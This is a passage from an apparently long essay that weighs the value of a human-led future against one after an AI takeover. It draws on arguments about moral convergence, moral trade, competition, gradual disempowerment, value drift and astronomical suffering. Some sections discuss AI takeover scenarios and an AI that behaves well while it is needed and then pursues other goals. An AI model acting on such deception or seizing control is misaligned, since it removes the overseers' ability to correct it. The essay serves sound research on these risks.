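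People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare them to two walkers who start from the same spot. After ten metres the walkers are close together whichever way they went, but after a hundred miles even a small difference in direction has taken them far apart. The comparison leaves out anything that might draw the walkers to the same place, such as one moral view having much better arguments than the others. The optimist and the pessimist disagree about whether anything like that exists.

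The abolition of slavery and the spread of democracy could be signs of such a pull. But people judge history by the values they got from it, so they would probably see progress however it had gone. Liberal values may also have spread because societies that held them did better economically, and that advantage could disappear once AI makes human labour worthless. The record is mixed even by a single standard. A total utilitarian might regret that American families shrank, since over a billion people would now live in the United States if the fertility rate had never dropped below four children per woman. They might also regret the rise of factory farming, which did not exist in 1900.

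Real progress often came because the people who were wronged protested, went on strike and built movements. Chickens can't do that, and people could design digital minds that never complain.

Superintelligent advisers would correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning, which would resolve some moral disagreements. But people would still have to want the advice and act on it. Politicians tend to choose advisers who share their outlook, and people may choose AI advisers the same way. People also may not act on the views they expect they would reach after reflection. For example, someone buying their partner a birthday present might suspect that, after countless years of reflection, they would see no reason to put their partner's interests above a stranger's, but few people would cancel the present because of this.

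Moorhouse and MacAskill also see obstacles to convergence whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, people may well discover them, but the truths could be so alien or demanding that people ignore them or avoid learning them. If there aren't, it is unclear why different people would reach the same views after reflection. Two people could both become classical utilitarians, who want as much pleasure and as little pain as possible, and still disagree about which experiences are best and what kind of brain or computer produces them most efficiently. On a linear view, each might think the other's universe almost entirely wasted.

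That last step depends on few futures being nearly as good as the best. If many are, people can disagree about the details and lose little value. So the dispute over convergence is partly about facts, such as where reflection would lead people and whether they would follow it, and partly a repeat of the earlier dispute about value.

### What would very rich people buy?

Another argument for pessimism starts from how people spend money. Aligned AI would do what its owners wanted, so its main effect would be to make the people alive at the time enormously richer. They would probably spend the new wealth much as they spend money now, on themselves, their families and their friends. In 2019, voluntary gifts and charity made up only about 3.1% of the median American household's spending, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics data. Americans are already many times richer than their ancestors,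 and it isn't obvious that they give away a larger share of what they have.

The market wouldn't correct this by supplying more benevolent AI either. Employers hire workers to work for them, not for all sentient life, and customers would choose AI systems the same way. Selfish spending isn't necessarily bad, since it can make the spenders happy. But it could also make other minds suffer, as farm animals do now, and few people would pay for some great goods. Hardly anyone today, for example, has children to increase total happiness in the world.

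The claim that people would use this power badly is a prediction about behaviour, and it doesn't require a fussy moral theory. Because it is about people in particular, it lowers H without implying anything about A. If the concern were instead that only a narrow range of futures is good, that range would be hard for a misaligned AI to reach too.

The main reply is that people soon run out of selfish things to buy. *Beyond Existential Risk* expresses this with what economists call quasilinear utility:

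U = f(x) + g(y)

Here x is what a person spends on themselves and y is what they spend on moral goods. The function f flattens out as x grows, while g keeps rising in roughly a straight line. Take someone whose utility is 1,000,000 × ln(x) + y, with both amounts in dollars. An extra dollar spent on themselves adds 1,000,000/x to their utility and an extra dollar spent on moral goods adds 1, so they spend only on themselves until x reaches $1 million. This person would give away nothing if they had $50,000, but 99.9999% if they had $1 trillion. A weak moral preference would then be enough to direct almost all the resources of space, and we could infer little from the 3.1% about what much richer people would do.

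The formula has two weaknesses. First, it assumes that every selfish want fades, but someone might want twice as many years of bliss twice as much, or want to collect as many galaxies as possible. One person's wish to be the richest alive is limited, but a million people who share it could compete without end. Second, g need not represent anything good. A person's steadiest desire could be to build temples to a favourite god, in which case extra wealth would produce more temples.

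Billionaires' donations offer a rough test. Forethought puts billionaires' combined wealth at about $16 trillion. A 5% return would give them $800 billion a year, and they donate about $50 billion, roughly 6% of that. The formula predicts that they would donate much more. But they presumably reinvest most of what they don't donate, so we can't tell from this figure what they will eventually want the money for.

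The behaviour of the very rich can also be read more hopefully. Much of their selfish spending goes on status, which may not require large amounts of matter or energy. People who never reflect on their values may have no particular use for distant galaxies, which would leave those galaxies mostly to people who have thought about what to do with them. That indifference is plausible in someone who wants a comfortable life, but less so in someone who wants a larger empire than their rival's. Patient people may also end up with more of the wealth, because they save more, and altruists have a reason to be patient. But people with very bad values can be patient too, and this shift in wealth could take so long that people settle who owns space first.

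A good future may require some altruism, even though selfish traders have made the world far richer without meaning to. Both sides of a trade usually benefit from it, but someone seeking their own good has little reason to create happy strangers, and may have reason to create servants with poor lives. Selfish people also might not buy even the best experiences if only a mind utterly unlike ours could have them.

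### Trade between people who disagree

People with different values could still do well by trading. Suppose most of humanity would be satisfied with common-sense utopia, and a minority are total utilitarians. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the minority, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. In this kind of moral trade, people give up what matters less to them for what matters more. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it is the most likely route to a mostly great future if only a narrow range of futures would count as mostly great. Superintelligent negotiators could find many such deals and make them impossible to break.

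Trade helps less when both sides hold linear views, because each side wants every galaxy and wants to use it in its own specific way. They could look for a hybrid, such as a society whose members are both blissful and wise. But even a perfect hybrid would only double what each of two equally powerful groups gets, and views that look alike may be especially hard to combine. For example, two people who each want the universe to worship a different god have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

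A different kind of deal could work even among people with linear and mostly selfish wants. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* imagines a million people who each own a galaxy. They all care a little about some shared good, perhaps flourishing new civilisations, but care a thousand times as much about making copies of themselves. Acting alone, everyone makes copies. If they all switch to the shared good, each person gives up one galaxy of copies and gets a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much, which leaves everyone a thousand times better off by their own standards.

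The gain depends on how many people hold power. A dictator with the same preferences would make copies, and so would a group of fewer than a thousand. The gain also depends on people keeping the deal, since each would prefer to make copies while the others pay for the shared good. Governments solve this problem today by taxing people. Voluntary contracts may not solve it, because people could avoid paying by altering their own minds so that they no longer cared about the shared good.

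If this can work, how selfish people are matters less than which goals they share. Those goals might not be good, since people could also pool their resources to punish wrongdoers too harshly. Or they might cooperate only with people like themselves. A nationalist who cares a hundred times as much about the nation as about all of humanity would gain ten times more by joining a billion compatriots than by joining ten billion people worldwide. Forethought also concedes that people today seem to give a roughly fixed share of their money, and rarely give much more when they learn that a charity does far more good per dollar than they thought. If that habit lasts, making the shared good cheaper won't persuade many people to spend much more on it.

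Trade also needs the right rules. A majority might ban the things a minority values most, or a few people might end up with all the power, leaving nobody with the right values able to bargain. Competition could also prevent anyone's values from shaping the result.

The negotiating skill that makes trade promising would also make threats more effective. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless he hands over resources. Whether he gives in or refuses, Bob may think the world is worse than it would have been without her. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

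How much damage threats would do depends partly on what is valuable. If people spend even a small share of resources on carrying out threats, Moorhouse and MacAskill expect trade to produce a mostly great future only if value has an upper limit, the limit applies after bad things are subtracted from good ones, and bad things don't count much more heavily than good ones. They are unsure about linear views, on which value grows in proportion to resources, when those views weigh good and bad about equally. They are pessimistic about the remaining views. If people could prevent such threats, trade would fall short of a mostly great future only on the linear views.

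## Would anyone be steering the future without AI takeover?

Good values improve the future only if someone can act on them. Companies, armies and societies compete, and those that refuse to do what competition rewards may lose ground to those that do.

### When competition sets the direction

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper for the Center for the Governance of AI, Guive Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future isn't bad by definition. The term excludes compromises that leave everyone slightly dissatisfied and competition that people set up on purpose, such as elections.

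Assadi's historical example is farming. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, so their populations grew larger and they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Yet early farmers were worse fed and had more disease than hunter-gatherers. The writer Jared Diamond called the change the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it.

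Something similar could happen to digital minds. If they can copy and modify themselves, the best workers among them will multiply, and they may gradually lose any trait that doesn't help them compete. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, they stop being conscious. In space, settlers who use every resource to reproduce and claim more territory might outcompete settlers with other plans. Even if someone later ended the competition and chose a direction, competition would already have shaped the values behind that choice.

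The modern world may make these competitive pressures look weaker than they are. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, for example, although this probably makes them less competitive. Assadi suggests two reasons why the freedom to make such choices might not last. Incomes are now far above subsistence, but they can't grow forever. Technology also changes so quickly that the most competitive institutions of one era don't have time to spread everywhere before the next begins, but they will spread if invention slows down.

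Assadi describes three conditions that could prevent this. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but do harm in the long run. Without one, rival powers might still coordinate, as the fishers of Alanya in Turkey did in the 1970s when they divided the sea into numbered spots, took turns at each and policed the system themselves. Or defence might become so much easier than attack that people could ignore their competitors. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands could do so until farmers had ships that could reach them.

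Nobody can count on any of these. No government has ever ruled the whole world, and even one that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny part of the time Earth has left. Some writers expect advanced AI systems to coordinate almost perfectly by showing one another their code. Assadi is unconvinced, because systems built like today's may understand their own workings little better than we understand our brains.

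If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions fail, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of these)

Assadi doesn't give numbers, but someone who put the three at 60%, 70% and 50% would get a product of 21%. To bring it below 1%, they would have to put each at about 21% or less, or give at least one a very low probability. The product is only a lower bound, since a world government could exist and fail to use its power. The calculation also assumes that neither extinction nor an AI takeover comes first. H rests on the same assumption, so the result can be used directly in an estimate of H.

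It is harder to say how far this should lower H. Assadi argues that winning a competition is different from being good, so an evolutionary future could fall drastically short of the best feasible one. But the present world is largely a product of evolutionary processes and contains many good things, and Assadi leaves open how good an evolutionary future would be.

Trying to stop competition might also be futile or dangerous. If leaders have little power over history, their decisions won't do much to stop it. A world government might end competition, but it could become a tyranny, and Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's warning that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Ending competition that way might lower H further.

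### Losing influence while every AI obeys

*Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that humans will lose control of the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces the people whom institutions rely on. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, told 80,000 Hours, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed."

People earn money by producing things for one another. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of American GDP, and for over a century about 60% of GDP went to pay for labour. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and because the customer's own work is worth something. If AI did all this work better and more cheaply, people could no longer earn money this way. Companies that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to companies that didn't. Duvenaud adds that this could happen even if everyone loved humans, because putting a human surgeon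 in charge of an operation would come to look irresponsible.

States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives them some leverage, such as soldiers' ability to refuse orders. Rentier states, which live mainly off income such as oil revenue, depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. A government that taxed AI companies and relied on AI police could ignore its citizens just as easily, and would have better tools for stopping a revolt before it began.

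Culture has depended on people too. Harmful ideas can spread, but until now they have needed living humans to carry them. Duvenaud mentions the Cathars, a now-extinct Christian sect that by his account rejected both violence and sex. If AI systems can create ideas and pass them on to one another, an ideology could do far more harm to humans and still survive.

People might hope to use one of these institutions to control the others. Suppose the government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income. This solves the immediate problem of lost wages, but people now depend on a state that no longer needs them. Meanwhile, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that profit to change laws and public opinion.

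None of this requires an AI to disobey its user. People who make clickbait videos often know they are wasting viewers' time, and many viewers know it too, but a maker who switches to something better loses views. Giving every maker an obedient AI would leave that incentive in place.

People might grow richer while losing their say in what the economy does, or AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy until people couldn't meet their basic needs. *Gradual Disempowerment* counts even the first outcome as an enormous loss of potential. Heavy dependence on AI doesn't meet the stricter test in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which requires that people lose both their influence and any realistic way to regain it.

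*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI systems. If the assistants distort their users' judgement but the teams still outperform people working alone, important work could drift away from human values while humans still take part in it.

### Would the people at the top lose control too?

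In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the researcher Tom Davidson accepts that most people could lose influence like this but doubts that everyone would. If wages disappeared, income would go to the human owners of capital, who could have AI systems invest it for them, and governments could tax whatever the AIs earned. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could ask truthful, superintelligent advisers where events were heading, and would have strong reason to make a deal. The slow pace of change would also give people time to respond to problems as they appeared. Davidson guesses that scenarios in which all humans lose power even though alignment is solved are a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

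Formal ownership may not give the owner much control, though. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the King's name, but the King has little say in how the government spends it. The comparison is imperfect, because English kings noticed they were losing power. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, which looks more like a takeover than a gradual loss of power.

Whether good advice would be enough depends on how hard it is to cooperate. In a comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the original paper's coauthors says the empirical crux is whether collective action problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. If rivals in an arms race all had superhuman AI diplomats, the diplomats might negotiate an end to it, or they might race to make binding commitments before the other side could. The coauthor is unsure which would happen. Duvenaud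 adds that governments may not let citizens have AI systems that would help them organise against the government.

Davidson also builds a version of the scenario that he finds more convincing than he expected. It has about twenty leading AI companies, several rival blocs and hundreds of firms selling AI products. The AIs don't seek power, but they are somewhat misaligned and very profitable to use. People who let the AIs spend resources on pointless projects get ahead of people who refuse, and come to believe that the projects are fine. Those who object use less AI and start fewer companies, so their share of the world shrinks. As in Assadi's account, competition changes what people want as well as what they do.

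All these stories may assume too little resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes only feedback loops that make the danger worse, even though people organise, protest and fight back when technology threatens them. The expectation of very advanced AI could itself cause social upheaval before the technology arrived. This is a good reason to doubt that people would lose power smoothly, but a weaker reason to expect them to steer the future, because such a conflict might end in an outcome that neither side wanted.

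If Davidson is right, a small group of powerful people would steer the future, and H depends on what they want. If *Gradual Disempowerment* is right, H could be low even if everyone in that group has excellent values.

### Descendants with different values

Values could also change beyond recognition without anyone losing a competition for power. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023) that our descendants were never going to be "aligned" with us, even without AI. Human cultures can differ enormously, and over the last 100,000 years they have changed at roughly the same rate as technology and the economy. Hanson expects that rate to rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. People alive today could then come into conflict with more powerful descendants whose values they don't share. On this view, much of the fear of AI is a fear of the future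 in general, which AI has made easier to imagine.

Hanson does recognise differences between ordinary drift and a takeover by a single AI that suddenly improves itself. The AI would not be biological, the change would be faster, and a lone AI would be less likely to respect the property of people it had made obsolete. Under ordinary drift, older generations have a better chance of living quietly off their investments. That matters to people alive today, but it doesn't show that the distant future would be better under drift.

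Hanson returned to the argument in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), a response to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In Hanson's summary, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that we can't infer from an AI's training what it will want once it is powerful, and that few possible minds contain anything of value. Hanson objects that this reasoning would count against any descendants changed by training or natural selection, including human ones.

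The usual reply is that values can drift only so far while humans hold them, a limit that would not apply if AI replaced us. Frank Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* paraphrases two debates in which Hanson's opponents make this case. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, suggests that core values, such as experiencing happiness, have persisted while customs changed. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz would be mostly content with a galactic civilisation that had the values of China in 2000 BC, because he thinks biological humans have something in common. Hanson answers that people in the past would have hated how we neglect gods, elders and family lines. He also expects AI to inherit many of our values, because AI that acts as though it shares them will sell better.

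Carlsmith thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that AI that fits into a human economy will have humanlike values. A system could learn to behave well at work and still pursue very different goals once it no longer needed its employers. This seems to be the weakest step in Hanson's argument, and the case for treating AI and human descendants alike depends on it.

Carlsmith takes the prospect of human drift more seriously. We are glad that the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values, but this is weak evidence that values have improved, because creatures who loved suffering would be equally glad that nobody had fixed theirs. A better test is whether Aristotle, after reflection, would be glad that we abolished slavery. If so, some of the change since then was progress by his own standards. Carlsmith concludes that if our descendants' values would horrify us even after reflection, we have a reason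 to steer the future more, not a reason to worry less about AI.

Hanson's argument narrows the gap between H and A, since it implies that future humans will be less like us, and future AIs more like us, than we might assume. It doesn't imply that either future would be bad. Hanson thinks joy is probably common among possible minds, and in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023) he argues that we should let our artificial descendants choose what to become. More recently he has worried that there is too little selection. In The Trajectory's *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, he warns that our civilisation is losing its ability to adapt and will probably collapse and be replaced by one that adapts better.

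### What an unsteered future does to the stakes

Suppose a future that people steer is worth 0.4, one that a single misaligned AI steers is worth 0.1, and one that competition shapes is worth 0.04, whoever is competing. If people were certain to steer without a takeover, and a takeover would put a single AI in charge, the long-run stakes would be 0.4 − 0.1, or 0.3. But if there is a 75% chance that competition would shape the human-led future, that future's expected value, H, falls to 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.04, or 0.13. The stakes then depend on what happens after a takeover.

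| After a takeover | H | A | Stakes (H − A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI takes control, and its future is worth 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| AIs face the same 75% chance of competition | 0.13 | 0.055 | 0.075 |
| One AI takes control, and its future is worthless | 0.13 | 0 | 0.13 |

In the first case, pessimism about steering reduces the stakes by nine-tenths. The AI ends the competition, which people probably couldn't do. *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future* also notes that a "singleton", a single power in control of everything, would eliminate coordination problems. But ending the competition is an improvement only if the AI's goals are better than whatever competition would have produced. In the last case they are worse, and the stakes are more than four times as large as in the first.

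The middle case applies if many AIs share power after a takeover. The same post warns that AI creates a faster-moving environment for selection, which would favour the most ruthless models and automated companies. Competition then lowers A as well as H. Because who holds power matters only if someone can steer the future, the stakes fall to a quarter of the original 0.3.

The 75% may depend on how people avoid a takeover. If they avoid one by learning to give AI systems the goals they intend, the same skill could help them steer the future. Assadi points out that such systems need not age or die, and that people could reset them if their goals drifted, so a civilisation could use them to preserve its values indefinitely.

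Duvenaud expects the gradual dangers to come before the sudden ones. People would first lose touch with an increasingly automated state and military, and a coup or some other rapid loss of power would probably follow. If he is right, preventing a takeover at the last moment would again tend to save a worse-than-average future, because people would already have lost much of their ability to steer it.

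## Could a human-led future be worse than an empty one?

People could waste most of what the future offers and still leave something better than an empty universe. H falls below 0 only if the bad in a human-led future would outweigh the good, and most writers who fear this have suffering in mind. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* divides the possible causes of suffering on a vast scale into side effects of large projects, deliberate harm, and natural processes.

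### Where the suffering could come from

Factory farming makes tens of billions of animals suffer each year, by Forethought's estimate, as a side effect of people wanting cheap meat. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, counted three or four farmed land animals and about 13 farmed fish for every living human. If people farmed animals the same way on other planets, the total would grow with each planet they settled. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think animal farming is more likely to shrink as substitutes get cheaper and moral concern widens, but they note that meat consumption per person had been rising for over fifty years.

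Wild animals are far more numerous. The same essay estimates that there are about 10,000 vertebrates and between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders per human. Many small species produce huge numbers of young, most of which soon die painfully. If settlers took ecosystems to other planets, the same would happen there. Anthony DiGiovanni, replying to the essay in *A longtermist critique of “The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive”* (2021), supposes a one-in-a-million chance that people fill a million Earth-sized planets with wildlife, or simulate the equivalent. The expected result is one more Earth's worth of wild animals, which could cancel out the good people would do by ending all wild-animal suffering on this Earth.

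Digital minds could outnumber both groups. Their owners could copy them cheaply and use them as workers, experimental subjects or game characters. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest that if the owners didn't care about such minds, the effects on them would be random, and so not bad on average. A commenter on DiGiovanni's critique disputes this because indifference to chickens has led to extreme confinement, disease, and breeding that causes chronic pain. The commenter expects that the chickens' wild relatives live better lives. When someone uses a being for a purpose unrelated to its welfare, the most efficient treatment may well hurt it. However, the designers of a digital mind could leave out the capacity to suffer, which a chicken farmer can't do.

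People also cause suffering on purpose. Anthis (2022), in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, lists revenge, punishment, war games and sadism among the motives that could persist after poverty ends. People might also carry out the kind of threat that spoils moral trade, perhaps by torturing simulated copies of a rival. A threat that works never has to be carried out, and rivals might protect themselves by committing in advance to ignore threats. But the threatened harm would still happen if one side committed to ignoring threats and the other to carrying them out.

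### Safety methods that could harm the AI

Some of the mistreatment could come from efforts to prevent a takeover. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) discuss AI systems that merit moral consideration, which they define as those with a non-negligible chance of having interests that count for their own sake. Their main example is Emma, an imaginary computer emulation of a human brain that a company builds in 2080 from scans of thousands of volunteers. The first version barely functions. Engineers adjust it by trial and error over the equivalent of several million years of brain activity until its processing resembles dreaming or psychosis. Emma needs about another million years of such activity before she can think coherently.

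The company then makes Emma safe by confining her, watching her and changing her goals, which resembles what is done or discussed for AI today. Most people would think it deeply wrong to do this to an innocent human. Bradley and Saad develop ten such challenges from ordinary moral judgements, including those about deception, wrongful destruction and causing pain. They argue that the challenges also apply to near-term successors of today's language models, if those systems merit moral consideration. Such treatment could occur on an enormous scale, because copying a finished system costs far less than developing it.

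They conclude that developers should delay creating such systems until they have resolved the ethical problems. They don't claim that aligning these systems ethically is impossible, or even unlikely, and they don't recommend leaving AI unaligned.

In the earlier calculation's terms, a safety method could raise the chance that people keep control while lowering H. If that chance rises from 80% to 90%, H drops from 0.1 to 0.08 and A is 0, the expected value of the future falls from 0.08 to 0.072. The long-run effect depends mostly on whether the mistreatment continues. A few harsh years of training would be a grave wrong to the minds involved but would hardly change H. H might be negative, though, if a civilisation treated all its digital workers like Emma.

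### The argument over extinction

Writers have mostly debated whether H is positive or negative when discussing human extinction. Brauner and Grosse-Holz first model a future in which humanity as it now exists spreads through space. That future is good if they weight each creature by its number of neurons, but bad if they weight it by the square root of that number. An animal with a ten-thousandth of a human's neurons counts for a ten-thousandth of a human under the first weighting and a hundredth under the second, so wild animals dominate the second total.

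They put more trust in an argument about what future people will want. Future people might share the values we would hold after reflection, care about things we think neutral, or want the exact opposite of what we want. The last seems by far the least likely, since values can differ in countless ways and few of those are exact reversals. People with powerful technology would therefore probably make far more of what we value than of what we abhor. Even if most of them ignored the minds that served them, a few altruists could create great numbers of minds built for happiness, and those might outweigh the side effects.

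DiGiovanni replies that future people could share most of today's values and still fill space with suffering, because most people want life to spread. Surviving civilisations will tend to be those that approve of survival whatever the consequences. Good outcomes may also need many things to go right together, while intense pain is bad on its own. Nearly everyone would find a world of pure pain terrible, but many would find a world of mindless pleasure only mediocre. If so, a civilisation that falls short of the ideal may produce much more bad than good.

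Anthis sets out the considerations on both sides in a long table and scores them. The hopeful considerations are the declines in violence, disease and poverty, people's tendency to want good more than harm, and the benefits of cooperation. The other side includes humanity's record with animals and with other humans, threats, and the likelihood that many future minds will be too weak to protect themselves or to have anything to trade. Anthis adds up the scores in several ways. About three in ten totals are weakly positive, about four in ten are weakly negative, and nearly all the rest are highly negative. The scores are one person's guesses, and several of the arguments overlap, so the totals summarize Anthis's opinion and are not a forecast.

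Factory farming can be seen as either accidental or intentional harm. No one set out to torment chickens, which suggests that the worst harms are accidents that a richer society could correct. But people have known about the harm for decades and have the power to stop it, so Anthis counts it as arguably intentional too. Brauner and Grosse-Holz's argument from what people want is convincing about outright malice but much weaker about harm that people find convenient to ignore.

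Both sides think that someone unsure whether H is positive or negative can place little hope in wiser descendants, who could choose not to settle space if that would do more harm than good. Descendants moral enough to hold back would probably have settled space humanely anyway, and those who would cause the most suffering wouldn't hold back. Brauner and Grosse-Holz modelled a future whose value has a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, and found that being able to defer the decision added only 0.07. Anthis calls the hope circular because it assumes that people will use their options well, which is what is in doubt.

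If the universe already contains suffering, perhaps among alien animals, a surviving humanity might relieve it. The essays also disagree about whether this expected relief would outweigh the harm. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that it would, assuming that future people will devote 40 times as much to aims we would endorse after reflection as to opposite aims. DiGiovanni would allow a ratio of 10 to 1 at most, which makes the expected harm larger than the relief.

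DiGiovanni still does not favour extinction in practice, because actively raising the risk of it would betray people with other values, discredit the cause of reducing suffering and make other catastrophes more likely. DiGiovanni and Anthis both recommend working to improve the quality of the future instead.

### Scores that can't fall below zero

MacAskill also wants more work on the quality of the future, but mostly on making good futures better. His reason for expecting more good than bad is similar to Brauner and Grosse-Holz's: people often do things because they are good, but seldom because they are bad. If that continues, extremely good futures are much more likely than extremely bad ones, and most of the difference people can make is between futures that are better than an empty one.

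*Better Futures* uses a model that multiplies factors between 0 and 1. The product can't be negative, so the model assumes that a human-led future can't be worse than an empty one. A critic of this assumption fears that people might spread wildlife that suffers, ignore the interests of digital minds or punish wrongdoers without limit. In that case, the critic adds, giving humanity more power could do harm.

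The objection greatly changes the numbers. In the version with five independent factors, the average future is worth about 0.03. If one factor, such as the treatment of digital minds, could fall anywhere between −1 and 1, the average would be 0 and half of all futures would be worse than an empty universe. The model can't let every factor go negative, because two negative scores would multiply to make a good future. It has to subtract suffering from the total instead. MacAskill's argument about people's intentions may justify expecting the total to stay positive, but the multiplication doesn't support that expectation.

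### How much does suffering count?

Two people can agree about everything that will happen and still disagree about whether H is positive or negative. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a human-led future would contain 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, and that each unit of suffering counts w times as much as a unit of happiness. That future is worth 100 − 10w, which is 90 if the two count equally and negative if w is above 10. So someone can think H is negative without having a low opinion of people, if they hold a suffering-focused view, which gives preventing suffering much more moral weight than creating happiness.

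The strongest of these views hold that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering. *Questioning the Value of Extinction Risk Reduction*, another reply to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, tests this intuition by asking whether a person would accept the worst conceivable torture in return for any amount or duration of happiness. Someone who thinks accepting would always be a mistake will probably put H below 0, because a civilisation spread across galaxies would almost certainly contain some extreme suffering.

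DiGiovanni defends such views by arguing that if happiness and suffering simply cancel out, then for any world of blissful people without pain, there is a better one in which even more people live in unrelieved agony, as long as it also contains enough others whose lives are barely worth living. Few people can accept that, but it is also hard to accept that a future that is wonderful for trillions of people would be worse than an empty universe because a few of them suffered terribly. DiGiovanni concedes that every theory in this area gives up some principle that looks undeniable, and concludes that people should be very unsure which theory is right. If someone finds several theories plausible, H could be negative on some of them and strongly positive on others.

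### When the alternative is worse

Even if a human-led future would be worse than an empty one, an AI takeover wouldn't be welcome if the AI-led future were worse still. An AI would probably settle space rather than leave it empty, and Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) warns that settlement by either people or misaligned AI could produce suffering on a cosmic scale.

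DiGiovanni gives a test for whether survival is better than extinction. Let H be the value of our future, r the chance that another civilisation replaces us if we go extinct, and x how many times as bad its future would be as ours. Extinction then has an expected value of rxH, so when H is negative, survival is better only if rx is greater than 1. If r is about 75%, as MacAskill guesses, the replacement's future would have to be at least a third worse than ours. After an AI takeover, the replacement is already here, so r is close to 1, and the AI's future need only be slightly worse than ours for the takeover to be worse than humans keeping control.

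A human-led future can be worse than an empty one and still be better than an AI-led one. In the earlier example, suppose the AI-led future would contain 5 units of happiness and 8 of suffering, so that it is worth 5 − 8w. If w is 20, the human-led future is worth −100 and the AI-led one −155. Both are much worse than an empty future, but takeover still lowers the value by 55. The AI-led future is better than the human-led one only when w is above 47.5. If the AI-led future contained 12 units of suffering, more than the human-led one, takeover would be worse at any weight, and the loss would grow with w.

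Brauner and Grosse-Holz reach a similar conclusion for the reader least inclined to agree with them. This reader gives suffering overwhelming weight, holds unusual values and doesn't expect to change them. To such a reader, targeted work against extinction from other causes probably looks neutral or unexciting, but preventing extinction by misaligned AI probably still looks good. The Foundational Research Institute's *Suffering focused AI safety* (2016) also treats misaligned AI as the main worry, because of the suffering it might cause rather than the human civilisation it would prevent.

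### Suffering as a by-product

An AI might cause suffering without aiming to. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) points out that pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour. A superintelligence that needed worker robots or software assistants might give them something like pain for the same reason. Humans also evolved empathy, partly because they had to raise children and live with one another, but a single AI in control of everything would not need to do either. Such an AI might also run detailed simulations of minds, or of the whole history of life, to learn about aliens or evolution.

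How much suffering this involves depends on the AI's goals. The standard toy example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Tomasik (2014), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, notes that once its factories were running, most of the work might be too routine to need conscious minds, much as an experienced driver hardly has to think on a familiar road. Human values are more varied. A civilisation that pursued art, company, adventure and games might run many more minds than a paperclip factory, and some of those minds could suffer.

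Tomasik compares the two cases using numbers he describes as made up. They measure only suffering, not happiness, and the units are arbitrary.

| Source of suffering | Indifferent AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Minds and subprograms that do the work | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Strange or extreme projects | −10 | – |
| Wild animals and simulated nature | – | −3.2 |
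| Simulations people value for their own sake | – | −100 |
| Sadists with computing power | – | −15 |
| Ways of making the universe larger or longer-lasting | −100 | −70 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | – | +50 |
| Total | −210 | −228.2 |

Tomasik estimates that the human-inspired future would be about 9% worse than the one controlled by an indifferent AI. Empathy would make its experiments less cruel, but people would want many more simulated worlds, and a few of those could be horrific. The ranking would reverse if the simulations people value caused 80 units of suffering rather than 100. Tomasik says that the error bars are huge and that this needs much more research.

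Later writers have not settled the question. DiGiovanni very tentatively expects unaligned AI to cause slightly less suffering than humans would, while Anthis considers the comparison extremely unclear. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think nearly all moral views would prefer a future inspired by human values. This is more plausible for views that count happiness as well as suffering, since an indifferent AI has no reason to create happiness. Someone who counts only suffering has no firm basis for thinking a takeover would be better or worse.

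### Almost getting it right

An AI with goals close to human ones could cause more suffering than an AI with random goals. Tomasik imagines designers who want an AI to create vast numbers of happy simulated people. To save computing power, the AI makes imperfect copies of people, who are prone to mental illness or driven mad by their surroundings. An AI with the goal of making paperclips would be very unlikely to create such people. If humans had kept control, they could have noticed the problem and fixed it. The danger is greatest when designers know enough to direct an AI toward human values but not enough to stop it if they get its goals wrong.

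The miss could be moral rather than technical. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* lists uncontrolled AI aligned with flawed values among the main causes of suffering it identifies. An AI that faithfully adopted today's attitudes to animals and then escaped anyone's control could preserve factory farming after people would have given it up, or extend it to digital minds.

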